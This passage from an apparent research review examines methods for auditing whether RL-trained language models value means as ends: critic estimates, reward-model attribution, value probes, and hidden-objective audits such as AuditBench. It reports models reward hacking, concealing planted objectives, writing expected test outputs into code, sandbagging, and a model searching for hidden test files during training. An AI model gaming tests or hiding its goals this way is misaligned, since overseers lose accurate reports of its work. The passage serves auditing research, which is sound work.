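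Both teams also train the critic directly on the final reward rather than on its own later estimates. In the chain of three states, A's value stayed at 8.1 on the first run after the reward disappeared. With the same step size, a critic trained on final rewards would have lowered it to 4.05. A leftover value in these models is therefore less likely to result from a correction that hasn't yet spread back to earlier states, though it could still result from poor generalization.

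### How closely the critic follows an answer

Language model critics often miss changes within an answer, which makes their step-by-step estimates less useful to an auditor. If a critic's estimate rose when the model found a password, for example, that would suggest the critic assigned some value to having it.

In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and compared its critic's estimates with measured success rates. They stopped an answer at several points, had the model continue many times from each, and recorded how often it succeeded. The success rate often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points while the critic's estimate hardly changed, and sometimes the estimate moved in the wrong direction. Li and colleagues call this "value flattening" and also found it in a simple maze game, where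 it became worse as the maze grew.

Part of their explanation is that every point in an answer has the same training target, the final reward $R$. For an answer with estimates $v_1, \dots, v_T$ and average $\bar v$, the critic's error splits into two parts:

$$\text{average squared error} = (\bar v - R)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(v_1, \dots, v_T)$$

The second part is the variance of the estimates, which grows as they spread out within the answer. Suppose a correct answer passes through two states with true success rates of 0.3 and 0.9. Accurate estimates have an average squared error of 0.25, but an estimate of 0.6 at both points has an error of 0.16. Over enough answers, including failed ones, the accurate estimates would still have the lowest error, so the formula doesn't make flattening inevitable, but it may help explain why a network would produce flat estimates. The other part of the explanation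 is that neighbouring states contain almost the same text, which pushes their estimates in the same direction. Training the critic at only three well-separated points per answer reduced its error by 36%, 11% and 21% at three stages of the answer.

A flat estimate is therefore weak evidence that a critic assigns no value to a password. The auditor could first check whether the critic detects steps that are known to matter, by sampling continuations as Li and colleagues did. An overall accuracy score isn't enough, because Li and colleagues' PPO critic became better at separating correct answers from wrong ones while its estimates varied less within each answer. A critic's fit to its training target can also mislead. Qi and colleagues found that when the target included the critic's own earlier estimates, the critic soon appeared to explain nearly all the variation in the target but still predicted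 the final reward poorly.

Larger critics don't seem to solve the problem. Shan and colleagues trained critics of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, ten times at each size, to predict the success of one fixed model. The average error was similar at every size and varied a lot with the random seed. They had more success with a critic that writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10. An auditor could read that reasoning, but it is a forecast of the actor's success and may not match what led the actor to take a step. The critic's prompt also includes the actor's success rate so far.

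The clearest example of a proxy in one of these critics comes from *CaPtain* (2026), which trains a language model to control a robot by writing code. The researchers gave the critic counts of the agent's actions, such as how often it had inspected the scene. Among attempts from the same starting point, this raised the critic's probability of ranking a successful attempt above a failed one from 0.773 to 0.862, measured before the robot had grasped anything. However, the counts were acting as a proxy for elapsed time, and training began to penalize the agent for inspecting the scene, even though inspection is a means to a good grasp. The researchers fixed this by limiting the critic to the physical state of the simulation. An auditor who judged the critic by its accuracy would have preferred the version with action counts, even though it was worse for training the agent.

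### Reward models

When there is no critic, the nearest substitute is often a reward model, which developers train on people's choices between answers and then use to supply the reward. A reward model scores a finished answer, whereas a critic predicts that score from an unfinished answer.

*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds attribution into the reward model. A sparse autoencoder is a network that re-expresses a layer's activations as many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to a recognizable concept. The paper's reward model drops the language model's later layers and computes its score directly from these features. If the last step is a weighted sum, each feature contributes its activation times its weight, so the auditor can calculate each contribution exactly.

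A weighted sum is convenient, but it makes means harder to tell from ends because the interaction between any two features is zero. Critic A, which valued a key only when a chest was closed, could not be written as a weighted sum of keys and chests. It would need a third feature for having a key while a chest is closed, and the auditor would have to recognize what that feature represented.

A reward model measures the apparent preferences of the people who compared the answers. Attribution can therefore help an auditor look for the conflation of means and ends that Marklund and colleagues describe, but it can't show whether a language model trained on the reward model's scores came to pursue what earned high scores.

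Reward can also mislead researchers who use it to label a model's internal features. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) treats high-reward answers as examples of good reasoning and low-reward ones as bad, then trains a sparse autoencoder on their activations. The two groups differed largely in whether the answer was complete and well formed, so a feature labelled "good reasoning" could easily have been detecting finished answers. A baseline that used only word frequencies separated the groups with an AUC (the ranking probability used for the robot critic) of 0.75 to 0.83, where 0.5 is chance.

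### Signals of success in the hidden states

A language model trained without a critic might still represent its chances of success in its own activations. As with the Sokoban agent, this representation would be better evidence about the actor than a separate critic, provided the model uses it.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained a probe to predict from one layer's activations whether the model would answer correctly. The probe's predictions were almost as good after they removed its least important inputs, even when less than 1% of the layer's neurons were left. The probe did only moderately well before the model had written anything, but its AUC was mostly above 0.8 by the end of the answer.

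To test whether these "value neurons" affect the model's performance, they set 1% of the neurons in a single layer to zero and measured accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. The table shows the average results for four early layers of a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Neurons set to zero | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Random | 74.6% |
| Chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
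| Chosen by Wanda, a method for finding important neurons | 65.8% |
| Chosen by the value probe | 20.3% |

The figure fell to 37.0% in the least affected layer and to 1.2% in the most affected. The edit that caused the fall to 37.0% changed accuracy on two tests of factual recall by only +3.6 and −3.0 percentage points, so it didn't simply break the model.

The experiment shows that reasoning depends on the neurons the probe uses to predict reward, but those neurons could matter for another reason, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen neurons may overlap with ones that have unusually large activations. A more direct test would be to raise the signal for one of two equally good steps and see whether the model chooses that step, much as Mini and colleagues redirected their maze agent with a false cheese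 signal.

The same study found neurons that track changes in the chance of success from one paragraph to the next, which correspond to temporal-difference errors. The researchers used these neurons to guide a search over possible continuations. In that case the search procedure does act on the signal, but the researchers added that procedure to the model.

Another weakness of using a probe to test for intrinsic value is that the probe may make mistakes the language model doesn't. The researchers train the probe to predict correct answers, so in ordinary conditions it should rate any useful means highly. If it also rated a useless password highly, the mistake might be the probe's alone, because its training, like the model's, included no useless passwords. Attribution could identify which neurons caused the high rating, but only an experiment on the model's choices could show that the model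 made the same mistake.

### Audits of planted objectives

Researchers can test auditing methods by planting an objective in a model and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. The best-known example is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue reward hacking, which means getting high scores in ways that the designers didn't intend, and to conceal this objective. Three of the four auditing teams found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

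This is encouraging for auditing in general, but Marks and colleagues deliberately trained the objective into the model. It did not begin as a means to reward, so finding it is a different task from finding a value that developed unnoticed while a model was learning to do something else.

Later audits have had mixed results. In a 2025 game cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, auditors who could only send prompts and read replies failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming. Another project that year replaced the human auditors with AI agents, which made it possible to repeat the game on the same model.

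*AuditBench* extends this approach to 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering the user or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in some models by training on example conversations and in others by training on documents that describe the behaviour. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right, which is a generous standard.

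The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used a second AI model to write many varied document openings for the model under test to continue. Tools that examine or alter activations helped less. They raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average slightly lowered it on models with the stronger training against confession. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall, although in one set of 16 runs they increased successes from 1 to 8 by pointing the investigator towards AI regulation.

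Some failures were like the one in CoinRun, where people had the evidence but didn't form the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which was a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. An investigator using critic attribution would also have to interpret the evidence to reach the right hypothesis.

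None of the tools uses a value estimate, and the training that planted these behaviours involved no critic, so the benchmark can't show how a critic audit would compare. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that this kind of narrow training may leave traces that are easier to find than those of a behaviour that emerged more gradually. In a closer test, auditors would examine a model that had learned to use some resource as a means and try to determine whether the model still pursued that resource where it was useless.

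### Means that no longer serve the task

A limited search found no experiment that isolates intrinsic value in a language model trained by reinforcement learning. There are reports of models seeking files, access or other resources, but these resources usually still help the model get a reward.

The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports that during training GLM-5.2 sometimes downloaded solutions from GitHub, or searched for hidden test files and used them to write its answer. It did this more often than its predecessor. The developers added a filter for suspicious actions, followed by a language model that judged them. A hidden test file is useful to a model whose reward depends on passing the tests, so these unwanted actions are ordinary instrumental behaviour under a reward that can be gamed. They would be evidence of intrinsic value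 if the model kept searching for test files on tasks that had none, or where finding them could not affect its score.

An experiment could test this with the same detour design as the mazes. Researchers would train a model on tasks where it had to collect a password to open a file, then freeze its weights and give it tasks with no locked files. Each action would use part of a limited budget, so collecting a password would leave less for the real task. The instructions would have to make it clear that nothing was locked, because otherwise the model might collect the password as a reasonable precaution rather than because it valued the password for its own sake.

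The researchers would also need to run the same tasks on the model from before reinforcement learning. Language models first learn from human writing, which is full of people who want money, access and influence, so a model might pursue a password without having been rewarded for using one. Only an increase in password-seeking over the earlier version would suggest that a means had become an end during reinforcement learning. If the researchers had trained the model with PPO and kept the critic, they could compare the critic's estimates with and without the password, on tasks with and without a locked file. GRPO has no critic, so they would have only the model's choices and whatever they could read from its activations.
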